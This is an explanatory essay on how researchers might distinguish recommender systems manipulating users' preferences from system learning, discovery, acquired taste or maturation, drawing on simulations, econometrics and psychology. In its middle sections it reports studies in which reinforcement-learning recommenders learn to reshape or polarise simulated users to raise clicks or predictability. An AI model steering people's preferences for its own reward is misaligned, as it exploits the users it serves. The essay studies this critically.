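# Telling preference manipulation apart from preference learning and discovery in recommender users

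## What is claimed when a recommender is said to change its users' preferences?

A recommender system is software that picks which few items each person sees from a catalogue too large to browse. Video services, music apps, online shops and social networks all use them. People who use such a service for a year or two often end up watching or buying different things than they did at first, and critics hold recommenders responsible for part of that change. The more serious charge is that the software changes what people want because people with the changed preferences are more profitable to serve. But tastes also change because people grow older, try unfamiliar things and get used to them. Telling these causes apart is partly a statistical problem and partly a philosophical one.

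### How a recommender works

In January, a viewer of a video service watches mostly football highlights. Each time she opens the app, the service has a history of what it has offered her and how she responded. A statistical model uses that history to predict how likely she is to click on each of a large set of candidate videos, or how long she would watch it. The service then shows her the videos that score best, a list called the slate. She picks something or closes the app, the service adds her response to the history, and engineers retrain the model on the new data. The rule that turns a history into the next slate is called a policy, and the terms "recommender" and "policy" are nearly interchangeable.

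The model also uses data from other people. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) explain in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that collaborative filtering, a common technique, assumes that users with similar behaviour or backgrounds have similar preferences. They add that platforms have largely given up on ratings, because past behaviour is a better predictor of behaviour. That leaves measures of engagement, such as clicks and watch time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a World Economic Forum podcast that to the algorithm, a person is simply a click history, perhaps the last hundred or thousand interactions.

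Recommenders can be trained to maximise only the user's next response (myopic) or the sum of responses over many steps (long-horizon). Long-horizon training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes myopic policies as traditional and long-horizon ones as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. Myopic training doesn't account for how tonight's recommendations affect a viewer's behaviour next week. Long-horizon training does, so it can favour a video she will probably skip if offering it raises her later clicks by enough.

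### What "preference" refers to

Economists usually infer preferences from choices, so someone who takes tea when coffee is also available has revealed a preference for tea. The idea goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Researchers can also ask people what they prefer, which yields stated preferences. But people misreport their preferences and are swayed by the wording of a question, and their choices are limited to the options in front of them. Psychologists also distinguish a desire, which has a single object and an intensity, from a preference, which compares alternatives. Franklin and colleagues adopt this distinction.

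Machine learning researchers often represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers. Carroll and colleagues give each user a vector *u* and each item a vector *x* of the same length, and define the value the user gets from the item as the product *u*ᵀ*x*. With only two features, sport and crime, a viewer with the vector (0.8, 0.1) gets a value of 0.8 from a pure football clip and 0.1 from a pure crime documentary. If her vector moves to (0.3, 0.7), her preferences have changed. Researchers cannot observe the vector directly, so they infer it from clicks, using an assumed rule for how preferences produce clicks. Most commercial systems do not estimate it separately from behaviour.

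Everyday usage of "preference" is looser still. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the term "unconscionably vague", since it sometimes covers a person's beliefs about the world, sometimes their mood and sometimes their psychological traits. Franklin and colleagues deliberately define it more broadly, as any conscious or automatic mental process that brings about liking or disliking, which includes habits. Our viewer might click on a documentary about burglars because she enjoys the genre, because she believes burglaries are rising in her town, because she feels anxious that evening, or because she opens the same channel on every bus ride without thinking about it. A recommender that changed any of these would change her clicks, but the harm would differ a good deal, since a mood may pass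 by morning and a false belief needs correcting.

The research literature uses the word "preference" loosely. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, state in a footnote that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. But their example shows why the reason behind a click matters. Two students have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics, even though their click histories are identical. In the narrow sense, a preference is a disposition to value some items over others, which describes Alice's interest in politics but not Bob's reason for clicking. The accusation that recommenders change their users' preferences depends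 on this narrow sense.

### The claim in its strong form

Russell made the best-known version of the accusation in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can do better by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict than by finding things they like, as its designers expect. A New Statesman article quotes him describing software that modifies its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to raise its own reward, and reports his view that users with more extreme preferences seem to be more predictable. On the podcast, he described a chain of content, delivered as hundreds of small nudges a day, that makes a person more susceptible to whatever comes next. He thinks this is an unintended by-product of the objective the companies chose.

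Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why a recommender could gain from changing a user's preferences. The service may have more content for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste for one kind of content produces more engagement than a lukewarm interest in several. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a reason based on accuracy instead. A system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by acquiring users who are easier to predict. A recommender scored on accuracy therefore gains from users who are more predictable, whereas one scored on engagement gains from users who are easier to satisfy. These can be different users, since a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but adds nothing to a count of clicks. Russell's version of the argument does not separate the two.

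It also combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is the causal claim that the recommender makes its users' preferences different from what they would otherwise have been. The second is that the training objective rewards the system for making such changes. The third is the moral claim that the change is manipulative.

A recommender can change users' tastes without being rewarded for it. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which even myopic systems influenced users in systematically undesirable ways. Training can also reward a change that a system never learns to bring about. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise performance, and revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. They distinguish both from an incentive the learner actually pursues. A system might not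 pursue an incentive to reshape users because the effect is too hard to learn, or because predicting existing tastes better improves performance more. Kasirzadeh and Evans test for pursuit by comparing the real policy with one that the same training process would produce if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies make different recommendations in at least one situation, the real policy exploits what they call user tampering.

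A change that the recommender causes, and that its training rewards, may still be welcome. Ashton and Franklin point out that some users like how content changes them, and Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. People disagree about what makes a change manipulative. Proposed criteria include whether the influence is hidden, whether it exploits a weakness, and whether the user endorses the change.

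Russell said that, according to mathematical models he and his colleagues had built, the algorithms have learnt to manipulate people. He also said on the podcast that the companies hold the decisive data, and that the data sets open to outsiders are suggestive but "not conclusive".

### Three simulated users

Several groups have made the claim concrete by simulating a recommender and its users. The results depend heavily on how the programmers made the simulated users behave.

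Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated one user who was shown five items from a pool of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. The more the user was interested in an item, the more likely they were to click on it. A click then changed that interest by a small amount, and not clicking changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. For the items that came to dominate, clicks raised interest. They tested five recommenders, including one with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests and two standard learning algorithms. Under four of the five, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicking reinforced most. Interests also drifted under the fifth, which chose items at random, but much more slowly. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions on the user, interest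 in an item that keeps reappearing will eventually exceed any bound. In this model, then, the change in interests comes mostly from how the user responds to items, and the recommender affects how fast it happens.

Krueger and colleagues used ten types of user and ten types of article. Putting an article at the top raised the user's interest in its topic relative to other topics. User types that liked their top articles also came back more often. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a user would pick. It was trained either in the ordinary way or as twenty parallel copies, with the most accurate copies replacing the least accurate every ten steps. The second procedure reached high accuracy sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. Among learners above about 60 per cent accuracy, it also produced more change in users for the same accuracy.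 Krueger and colleagues stress that shift occurs in this environment "by construction". Their finding is that selection among copies can reveal an incentive that ordinary training leaves hidden, even though the stated goal is the same in both conditions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes thirty recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each simulated user consists of three click probabilities, one for each type of source. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. Under a hand-written rule, an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a probability of 0.75. Research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation inspired this rule. The recommender receives only counts of articles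 and clicks. It learns by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that estimates how much total reward each choice will eventually bring.

For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, the resulting policy tests a left-wing user with centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it offers mainly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicks, and in the second half it offers left-wing articles, which the user now clicks more often. A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Showing eight right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks (8 × 0.3), but if that lifts the left-wing click rate to the ceiling, the last fifteen recommendations gain 5.25 (15 × 0.35). The policy treats right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. For centrists, on whom the rule has no effect, it simply recommends centrist articles.

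A much simpler policy, which chose sources at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a warning, because training kept converging on the polarising policy even though less polarising ones did about as well. The result also means that steering the user added little reward in this environment.

These simulations cannot show that real users change as the simulated ones do, because in each case the programmers wrote the change in. The models also use conflicting rules. When a left-wing reader ignores a right-wing article she is shown, her interest in right-wing articles rises in the Krueger model. In the Jiang model it falls, for any item in which clicks reinforce interest. In the Kasirzadeh and Evans model it stays the same and her interest in left-wing articles grows. These rules can hardly all be right about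 the same reader, and Jiang and colleagues concede that the real dynamics of users' interests are typically unknown. The simulations do support the claim that if people respond to exposure in some regular way that a system can exploit, certain kinds of training will produce a system that exploits it. Whether people respond this way is an empirical question, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured.

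### Six explanations for one change in the record

By June, the viewer who watched football highlights in January watches mostly true crime. Ashton and Franklin observe that when a system keeps retraining, it becomes difficult to know whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Her change in viewing has at least six possible explanations.

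1. System learning. She has read true-crime books for years, but the service had no way of knowing and rarely offered her the genre. A stray click in February improved its estimate of her. Her taste is what it always was.
2. Discovery. She had assumed that the genre was all gore. A recommended documentary turned out to be about patient detective work, and she found that she liked it.
3. Taste built by exposure. The first few videos bored her. After thirty she knows the presenters and the famous cases, and the next video is worth more to her than it would have been in January. Economists call this state dependence: past consumption itself changes how much a person values similar things later.
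4. Maturation. She is seventeen, and football was a younger enthusiasm. She would have drifted towards crime stories that spring with no recommender at all.
5. A change in what is on offer. The service lost its football rights in March and bought a large crime catalogue. If the highlights came back, so would she.
6. Manipulation. The policy had picked up that viewers who acquire a crime habit click reliably for months. It fed her frightening clips late at night, when she was tired and least likely to stop, until the habit took hold. She would object if she knew.

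Several of these explanations can hold at once. Manipulation can work through repeated exposure, for example, and a discovery in February can become an acquired taste by May. If system learning or the new catalogue explains the record, her preferences never changed, and if she simply grew up, they changed without the recommender's help. Acquired taste and successful manipulation would both make it true that the recommender changed her preferences, though only the charge of manipulation is a complaint. Discovery is harder to classify. The recommender did affect what she now chooses, but she could have gained a new preference or found out about an old one, and her viewing history doesn't favour either description.

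## Why can the same behaviour mean learning, discovery or manipulation?

A longer viewing history would not settle the matter, because preferences stay hidden and the policy picked each slate based on the user's earlier choices. Carroll and colleagues model this as a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes over time and produces the observed data. The hidden state here is everything about the user that bears on her future behaviour, including her preferences. Each slate shifts that state, which affects what she picks next. A run of cooking videos may therefore appear in her log because she always liked them, or because earlier ones gave her a taste for them. When two explanations give the data the same probability, more data of the same kind cannot favour either, and statisticians call this an identification problem.

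### A rise from 20 to 60 per cent

Suppose the service offers a viewer 100 cooking videos in January and she watches 20. In March it offers another 100 and she watches 60. To infer her taste from these counts, a researcher needs a choice model, an assumed rule for how preferences and the slate determine the probability of choosing each item. The logit model, a standard choice model, uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that she watches a video to the probability that she doesn't. Her log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, in January and ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in March. The rise, calculated from the unrounded values, is about 1.79.

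We can write the log-odds as *a* + *m*, where *a* is her taste for cooking videos in general and *m* is how well the particular videos on offer suit her. In January the service has no data about her to guide its choice of cooking videos, so we can set *m* to zero, which makes *a* equal to −1.39. Her taste may then have changed, raising *a* by 1.79 while *m* stayed at zero. Alternatively, the service may have learned that she finishes short recipes and skips chatty hosts, and chosen videos to match, which raised *m* by 1.79 without any change in *a*.

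The likelihood of the log is the probability that an account assigns to it. For these 200 offers, it is 0.2²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰ × 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, multiplied by the probability that the policy would pick those slates. The first part is the same for both accounts because each gives her a 20 per cent chance of accepting in January and a 60 per cent chance in March. The second is the same because the policy picks slates from the history alone, without access to her taste. Any mixture of the two accounts, such as a rise of about 0.9 in each term, has the same likelihood. Even a thousand times as many offers at the same rates would not distinguish these explanations.

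The log does list the individual videos, so an analyst could compare similar ones across the two months. If the user was already accepting 60 per cent of short recipes in January, better selection explains the March rate. But this comparison requires similar videos to have been offered in both months, and a policy that learns tends to stop offering what she refuses. The analyst also has to know which features matter to the user.

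A small experiment can distinguish a change in her taste from better selection. The service draws some cooking videos at random in January, offers them to her regardless of what the policy predicts, and offers the same ones again in March. They suit her equally well on both dates, so only a change in *a* can change her response. In January she accepts 20 per cent of them under either explanation. In March she accepts 60 per cent if her taste changed, and still 20 per cent if the selection improved. If each explains half of the rise, she accepts about 38 per cent. With 25 test videos, a change of taste would produce about 15 acceptances and better selection about 5, give or take two or three. She may remember the January videos, so a fresh random draw from the same pool would be safer.

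The test videos show whether her taste changed, but not why. It might have changed because she moved into her first flat in February. To measure the recommender's effect, the service would have to randomise what people see between tests. For two months, some users would get the policy's slates and others would get random ones, and then everyone would take the same test. Growing up and moving house would affect both groups alike, so a systematic difference between them would come from the slates.

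Such tests use exploratory recommendations, which the system does not expect to be the best for the user. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) point out in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that these recommendations deprive her of something better and may annoy her, while much of the benefit may go to other people, whose tastes the system can then predict more accurately. They describe the classic recommender as making no exploratory recommendations and learning only from what people do with its ordinary ones. In that kind of data, users' tastes are correlated with what the system chose to show them.

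### Taste or belief

Suppose the figure for the test videos is 60 per cent, so selection is not the explanation. The viewer may still want exactly what she wanted in January. Most videos are what economists call experience goods, products whose quality buyers can judge only by consuming them, such as novels or restaurant meals. A person decides whether to watch a video based on how good she expects it to be, and she can be wrong.

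Suppose her log-odds of accepting a cooking video are *w* × *q* − 3, where *w* is how much she values a good cooking video, *q* is the share of cooking videos she expects to be good, and 3 is the value of her time. With *w* at 4 and *q* at 0.4, she accepts about 20 per cent. If a few pleasant surprises raise *q* to 0.85, she accepts about 60 per cent, though what she values has not changed. If *q* instead stays at 0.4 and *w* rises to 8.5, she also accepts about 60 per cent. Her acceptance rate on the random test videos is therefore the same in both cases.

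Boutilier and colleagues lean towards explaining the behaviour as a change in belief. Behavioural economists speak of "preference construction" when people form their preferences in the course of choosing. Boutilier and colleagues suggest in a footnote that some of this may be a change in what the user knows, which lets her apply preferences that were already well formed. This explanation fits many cases of discovery, but it is too convenient as a general rule, because one can redescribe almost any new taste as finding out what one liked all along. The distinction between a change in knowledge and a change in preferences is useful only if a test could show either one.

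One such test gives people the information without the exposure. The service picks users at random and shows them reviews, or an honest summary of what the cooking videos contain, but no videos. If they then accept the test videos about as often as people who spent two months watching, a change of belief is enough to explain the rise. If the reviews have no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the users may distrust reviews or may be unable to learn from a description what watching the videos is like.

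The pace of change is another clue. A sensible learner revises her beliefs less as evidence accumulates. If her January impression counts as much as four videos, the first video she watches moves her belief by a fifth of the difference between what she expected and what she saw, and the ninety-sixth moves it by a hundredth. A taste that grows with exposure wouldn't necessarily slow at that rate, but it may level off for other reasons, such as boredom, so the clue is only suggestive.

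### Habit or lasting differences between people

Analysts at a platform usually pool data from millions of viewers, and they find that people who watched cooking videos last month are more likely to watch them this month. Watching may have created the taste, or these people may already have liked cooking videos more than other viewers did. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) examines the same problem in employment data, where married women who had worked in the past were more likely to be working now. Heckman calls this true state dependence if past work changed the women's preferences, prices or constraints, so that an otherwise identical woman without the experience would behave differently. He calls it spurious if the women differed all along in some lasting way that the data do not measure, and past work only reflects that difference.

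Heckman's illustration uses urns of red and black balls, where drawing red stands for working that year. Suppose each woman's urn has a different mix and she puts every ball back. Her past draws help to predict her next one because they reveal what kind of urn she has, but drawing red doesn't change the urn. Now suppose all the urns start out identical and each red draw adds more red balls. Past draws again help to predict the next one, but now because they changed the urn. Heckman also describes a drifting urn, in which random balls replace some of the contents after every draw, whatever colour was drawn. Older draws then predict the next one less well than recent draws do, and the colour drawn still has no effect on later draws.

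Fixed differences between users can look like a large change in taste. Suppose half of all users have a 20 per cent chance of accepting any cooking video, the other half have a 60 per cent chance, and nobody's taste ever changes. Of the users who accepted the last video, 50 per cent accept the next one, compared with 33 per cent of those who refused it. An analyst who ignored the two kinds of user would conclude that accepting one video raises the chance of accepting the next by 17 percentage points. A recommender makes this worse because it offers more cooking videos to people who accept them, so the users who liked the genre from the start see the most of it.

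Heckman's remedy is to follow the same people over time and give each of them a separate baseline, because otherwise the estimated effect of the past is too high. When he allowed for very general differences between the women, past employment still mattered for those beyond their childbearing years, but its effect looked weak for younger women. Estimates that accounted poorly for these differences "dramatically" overstated the effect of past employment. He also found that the unmeasured differences faded over time, as in the drifting urn, so a fixed baseline for each person cannot fully capture them.

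Supermarket records show that shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that this inertia remains after flexible controls for differences in taste, and that passing moods which last over several purchases do not account for it. They compared three explanations. Buying a brand may change the shopper's preferences and create a form of loyalty, looking into other brands may take effort, or the shopper may still be learning how good the brands are. They report that their data are consistent with loyalty, but not with search or learning. This is fairly good evidence that, for ordinary packaged goods, consumption itself changes what people value.

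That result does not carry over to recommenders without further work, because a supermarket shelf looks the same to every customer, whereas a recommender's slate depends on the user's own history. Even the supermarket estimates are fragile, because shopping records begin long after people started shopping. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2020) finds that common ways of filling in the missing early purchases can misstate the effect of past purchases by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long records. The paper's correction assumes that prices and choices have settled into a stable pattern, which Simonov and colleagues consider plausible for mature products. This assumption is much less plausible for a video service that keeps retraining its policy on users who arrive with years of viewing elsewhere.

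An experiment that withdraws the exposure avoids most of this. The service takes people who watch a lot of cooking videos, stops offering such videos to a random half of them, and two months later gives everyone the test videos. If watching had maintained the taste, the half that went without will accept fewer. If these people had always liked cooking videos, both halves will accept about the same share. The service has to compare the two halves with each other, not each person with their own past, because tastes may drift over the two months anyway. Equal shares do not rule out an acquired taste, because someone who learned to cook from the videos may keep the interest for life.

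### Why a choice model is unavoidable

The cooking example assumed the logit model. Carroll and colleagues also assume a known choice model, and they defend this in an appendix as "almost a necessity", because they would otherwise have to learn both how preferences change from one moment to the next and how preferences produce choices. The Baum–Welch algorithm is a standard way to learn both parts of a hidden Markov model from the observations alone. But they say it requires the hidden state to change linearly and the researcher to know how many dimensions the state has, and they expect neither condition to hold for real users. They judge the problem too hard without the choice model or some other assumption in its place.

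The logit model multiplies the value of each item by a number β, which governs how consistently people choose what they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random. Suppose a viewer picks cooking over gardening 60 per cent of the time in January and 90 per cent in March. Her log-odds grew from 0.41 to 2.20, a factor of 5.4. This could mean that the difference in value between cooking and gardening is now 5.4 times as large, or that she values both as before but β is 5.4 times as large. Her choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in value, so a researcher has to fix one of them by assumption. This matters for Stuart Russell's accusation, which is partly that recommenders make people more predictable, because a more predictable user looks like a user with stronger preferences unless the choice model separates the two.

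Users' choices also depend on things other than their preferences. Boutilier and colleagues list anchoring, framing and an item's position on the page among the influences that make behaviour an unreliable guide to preferences. If the service moved cooking videos to the top of the slate in February, some of the rise from 20 to 60 per cent would come from the move. A choice model that ignores position would treat that part of the rise as a change of taste.

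Carroll and colleagues tested how a wrong choice model affects their estimates. They simulated users whose β depended on what they liked, then gave their estimation method an incorrect β for each taste. With this moderate error, the method still predicted preferences about as well as a benchmark that knew exactly how the users' preferences changed, but larger errors made the results worse. Worse choice models also predicted the users' actual choices less well. Real data include choices but not preferences, so a company could compare candidate models by how well they predict choices it has held back.

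This check catches a choice model that predicts badly, but the two accounts of the cooking videos predict equally well, so both would pass. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply exactly the same choices. This caused no trouble in their experiments, which they attribute to the mathematical form they allowed those beliefs to take. They could tell because they had programmed the simulated users and could look up the right answer. With real people, the form of the model would still select one answer among many, but nobody could check whether it was right. Carroll and colleagues mention that researchers could do without a choice model by predicting and comparing only behaviour, but the results would then no longer support conclusions about preferences.

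### When the recommender misreads its users

So far, the recommender's mistakes have appeared only as a poor fit that improves with time. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, studies how such mistakes affect the recommendations. In his model, each user has a fixed type, either majority or minority, and likes only that type's content. The system sees a signal equal to the user's type plus an error. It is benevolent and recommends content for whichever type is more likely given the signal.

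If the errors are symmetric between the two types, minority content never gets a larger share of recommendations than the minority's share of the population. When the signal is vague, the system relies on what most people like. Suppose the minority is 20 per cent of the population and the errors are bell-shaped. With no errors, 20 per cent of recommendations are for minority content. This falls to about 16 per cent when the spread of the errors is half the distance between the two types' average signals, and to about 6 per cent when the spread equals that distance.

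Suppose a service's measurements improve over a year, so that niche content rises from 6 to 16 per cent of recommendations. From outside, the public would seem to have acquired unusual tastes, although nobody's tastes change in the model. If the signals got worse instead, the minority would seem to conform. This pattern depends on errors being symmetric between the two types. If errors can differ arbitrarily between them, Haupt proves that minority content can receive anything from nothing to twice the minority's share. It receives twice the share when the signals flag every member of the minority and an equal number of people from the majority. An analyst who corrects for measurement error therefore has to know what kind of error it is, not just its overall size.

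Because the types are fixed, preferences in the model never change. Real users' preferences may be less stable. If watching something builds a taste for it, as buying seems to do for groceries, then a wrong guess in January about what a person likes affects what she sees in February, and that partly shapes what she likes by March. Her preferences would have really changed, but the change would be hard to detect afterwards because the guess would now be correct.

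### What a cause leaves open

With random slates, information without exposure and withdrawal of exposure, a service could in principle sort much of the change in its users' behaviour by cause, but it still wouldn't have a measure of manipulation. Suppose the tests give the same results for two users, showing that their taste for cooking videos rose by 1.79, that watching the videos raised it, and that random slates would not have done so. One of them had just left home and was glad to be getting interested in food. The other is recovering from an eating disorder and has been trying to avoid these videos. Because of cases like these, Ashton and Franklin write that "causal analysis alone won't cut it" and want to know how users feel about the change.

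Changes of belief and system learning can also involve manipulation, though they look more innocent. A service can produce a change of belief that resembles discovery by showing a newcomer only the best videos in a genre, so that she expects far more of the rest than they deliver. System learning leaves preferences unchanged, but it may consist of learning that a certain viewer cannot resist another episode after midnight. Many people would call it manipulative to offer her one every night at that time, even though a test with random videos would show no change in her taste.

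## How do tastes change when no recommender is steering them?

Someone who has just left home would start eating differently even without watching cooking videos. People come to like things they encounter often and to value things they have chosen. Their tastes also change as they grow older and learn to enjoy things that once seemed difficult. Before blaming a recommender for a new taste, a researcher needs to know how much change these processes produce on their own. The evidence is limited because laboratory experiments, which can assign exposure at random, often last only minutes, and listening records, which cover months or years, come from people who already use recommenders.

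### Repetition and boredom

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people come to like something more merely by encountering it repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. This can happen even when they don't remember the earlier encounters. *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) describes a 1980 experiment in which Zajonc and a colleague showed people several polygons, five times each, for a thousandth of a second at a time. The participants then saw pairs of one old and one new polygon. They preferred the old one 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50, but identified it as the familiar one only 48 per cent of the time. This is hard to describe as discovery, because the participants had learned nothing about the polygons that they could report.

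Szpunar and colleagues tested the effects of longer repetition. In their first experiment, 50 students heard short sequences of piano notes 4, 16 or 64 times. Some counted the notes, while others followed a Stephen King story in one ear as the notes played quietly in the other. Everyone then rated how much they liked these sequences and some new ones on a seven-point scale. The students who had followed the story liked sequences more if they had heard them more often. Among those who had counted notes, average ratings stayed between 3.72 and 3.85 regardless of how often they had heard a sequence. In a later experiment with more realistic music, close listeners' ratings rose with repetition and then fell.

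A common explanation is that two processes oppose each other. Familiarity raises liking by removing people's wariness of new things, while boredom builds up and eventually outweighs this effect. The turning point varies widely. According to Szpunar and colleagues, liking often levels off after about ten exposures, but it peaked at five for reproductions of artworks in one experiment and had not fallen after 80 in others. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* cites a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves, which found that liking rose and then fell. That pattern held for visual material but not for sounds, which fits poorly with the result for close listeners.

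The effect of repeated exposure also depends on how much people like something at first. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant odours but did not change for unpleasant or very pleasant ones. If the same holds for videos, repetition alone can turn indifference into mild liking but will seldom overcome a real dislike. These results also count against the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, in which interest in an item that keeps reappearing grows without limit.

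### Valuing what one has chosen

The psychologists Dan Ariely and Michael Norton argued in 2008 that people come to value what they have chosen, so a choice can create a preference as well as express one. In the usual experiment, a participant rates a set of items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates them all again. Her rating of the chosen item tends to rise, and her rating of the rejected one tends to fall. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write that researchers first attributed this to people easing the discomfort of a choice or inferring their tastes from their own behaviour. Later work gave a larger role to learning.

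Part of the effect may be a statistical artefact. Suppose a listener gives two songs 5 out of 7, but her ratings are imprecise, and her real liking for each song is equally likely to be 4.5 or 5.5. Half the time, she really likes one song a point more than the other, and she chooses that one. If her second ratings are accurate on average, they will show a one-point gap in those cases and no gap in the rest. Over many such listeners, the chosen song is rated half a point higher on average, although nobody's liking has changed, because the choices revealed differences that the first ratings had missed.

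Researchers can measure the artefact by asking a second group to rate everything twice before choosing. Their choice comes too late to affect either rating, so any gap between the song they choose and the one they reject must come from selection. In the example, this group would also show a gap of half a point. Only a larger gap in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second would be evidence that choosing changes preferences.

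Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences most often when they are weak or uncertain to begin with. That is plausible, but people with uncertain preferences also give the least precise ratings, so the artefact would be largest in the same cases. Kanwal and Tran also cite brain-imaging studies in which difficult choices led to lasting changes in how the brain represents value. These studies need the same control, because sorting items by choice also sorts them by any difference that existed before the choice.

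### Growing older

*Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2025) studied how listening varies with age, using records from the music service Last.fm. The records cover 15 years, more than 40,000 users and over 542 million plays, according to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*. Teenagers mostly follow current popular music. People explore more artists and genres as they become adults, and later their listening narrows and becomes more individual. Older listeners still play new music but keep going back to the songs of their youth.

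A 15-year record cannot follow anyone from age 15 to 65, so a picture of taste over a whole life has to combine people born in different decades. Some of the difference between a teenager and a pensioner may come from when they were born, for example from growing up with streaming rather than vinyl. Comparisons within childhood are less affected by this problem. *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* (2019) reports that rock's share of listening peaks at 20.4 per cent among those aged 15 and 16. Electronic music's share falls from 12.9 per cent among children aged 6 to 12 to 10.6 per cent at 15 and 16, and is higher again among older listeners.

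Adults' tastes seem to be much more stable, at least over a few months. *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (Way, Gil and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people's tastes change when they move to another state, using the records of over 16 million Spotify users in the United States. The study matched 592,716 people who moved in the summer of 2017 with people of the same gender and age group who stayed in the state the movers had left. It sorted the 10,000 most-streamed artists into 200 genres and compared what each person played before and after the summer. In samples of these pairs, the movers' tastes did not shift detectably towards the new state or away from the old one.

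To study older moves, Way and colleagues assumed that people who spent Thanksgiving and Christmas in another state used to live there. Of these people, 64 per cent still had tastes closer to their old state's than to their current state's. Moving had made some difference, since 57.5 per cent were closer to the new state's tastes than matched listeners who had stayed behind, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if moving had no effect. Listeners of all ages mostly played recent music, but they also especially liked songs released when they were between 10 and 20. *Universality of preference behaviors in online music-listener bipartite networks* (2022) reports a similar pattern among users of a Chinese streaming service.

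These figures give a rough idea of what to expect. If a forty-year-old's favourite genres change completely within three months, something unusual has probably happened, but the same change is much less surprising in a seventeen-year-old. The figures cover only broad genres, so they miss changes within a genre, and tastes in video or news may be less stable than tastes in music.

These records do not show how people's tastes would develop without recommenders. The University of Gothenburg notes that Last.fm users share what they play on platforms such as Spotify. A recommender that keeps offering people more of what they have already played could narrow their listening year by year, which would look like an effect of age. Streaming can also make tastes look more stable than they would without it. Way and colleagues point out that people who move can now take all their music with them, while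 radio stations used to decide much of what they heard. They think the same analysis might have found more change thirty years earlier, but station managers would have helped steer that change by choosing the records.

### Learning to enjoy something

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that an apparent change of taste can be a growing ability to enjoy something. Someone who has listened to a lot of jazz gets more out of the next record because she can follow it. Economists call this ability consumption capital. In a simple version, the value of an hour of jazz is *t* × *s*, where *t* is her taste and *s* is her listening skill. If *t* stays at 2 while *s* grows from 0.5 to 1.5, the value of the hour rises from 1 to 3. We cannot tell from her choices alone whether *t* or *s* grew, just as we could not separate taste from belief in the cooking example.

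Testing her skill separately would help. If she can now tell two saxophonists apart and also enjoys jazz records she has never heard, skill is a good explanation. If she likes only the records she has heard many times, mere exposure explains more. The test is imperfect because Zajonc and his colleagues found that repeated exposure can also raise liking for unfamiliar things. Stigler and Becker's approach also limits what economists can say about manipulation. If they assume that tastes never change, no recommender can change them, so a complaint about manipulation has to be about which skills and habits the recommender built.

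People also have to find out what they value, and everyday life can make this difficult. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) models a consumer who learns from the difference between how much she expected to enjoy something and how much she did. When she has experienced two goods together, a surprise about one also changes her estimate of the other. For example, someone who hears jazz only at a friend's dinners may not be able to tell whether she likes the music or the company. She could be wrong about her own tastes for years without any recommender influencing her.

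### How an accurate recommender can prevent a taste from forming

Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, combines consumption capital with boredom in a model published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, he imagines a recommender testing early hip-hop in 1978 on listeners used to disco and funk. Few of them would have liked it at first, so the recommender would have stopped playing it. It would have correctly predicted that they would not enjoy the next track, but they would never have heard enough hip-hop to acquire the taste.

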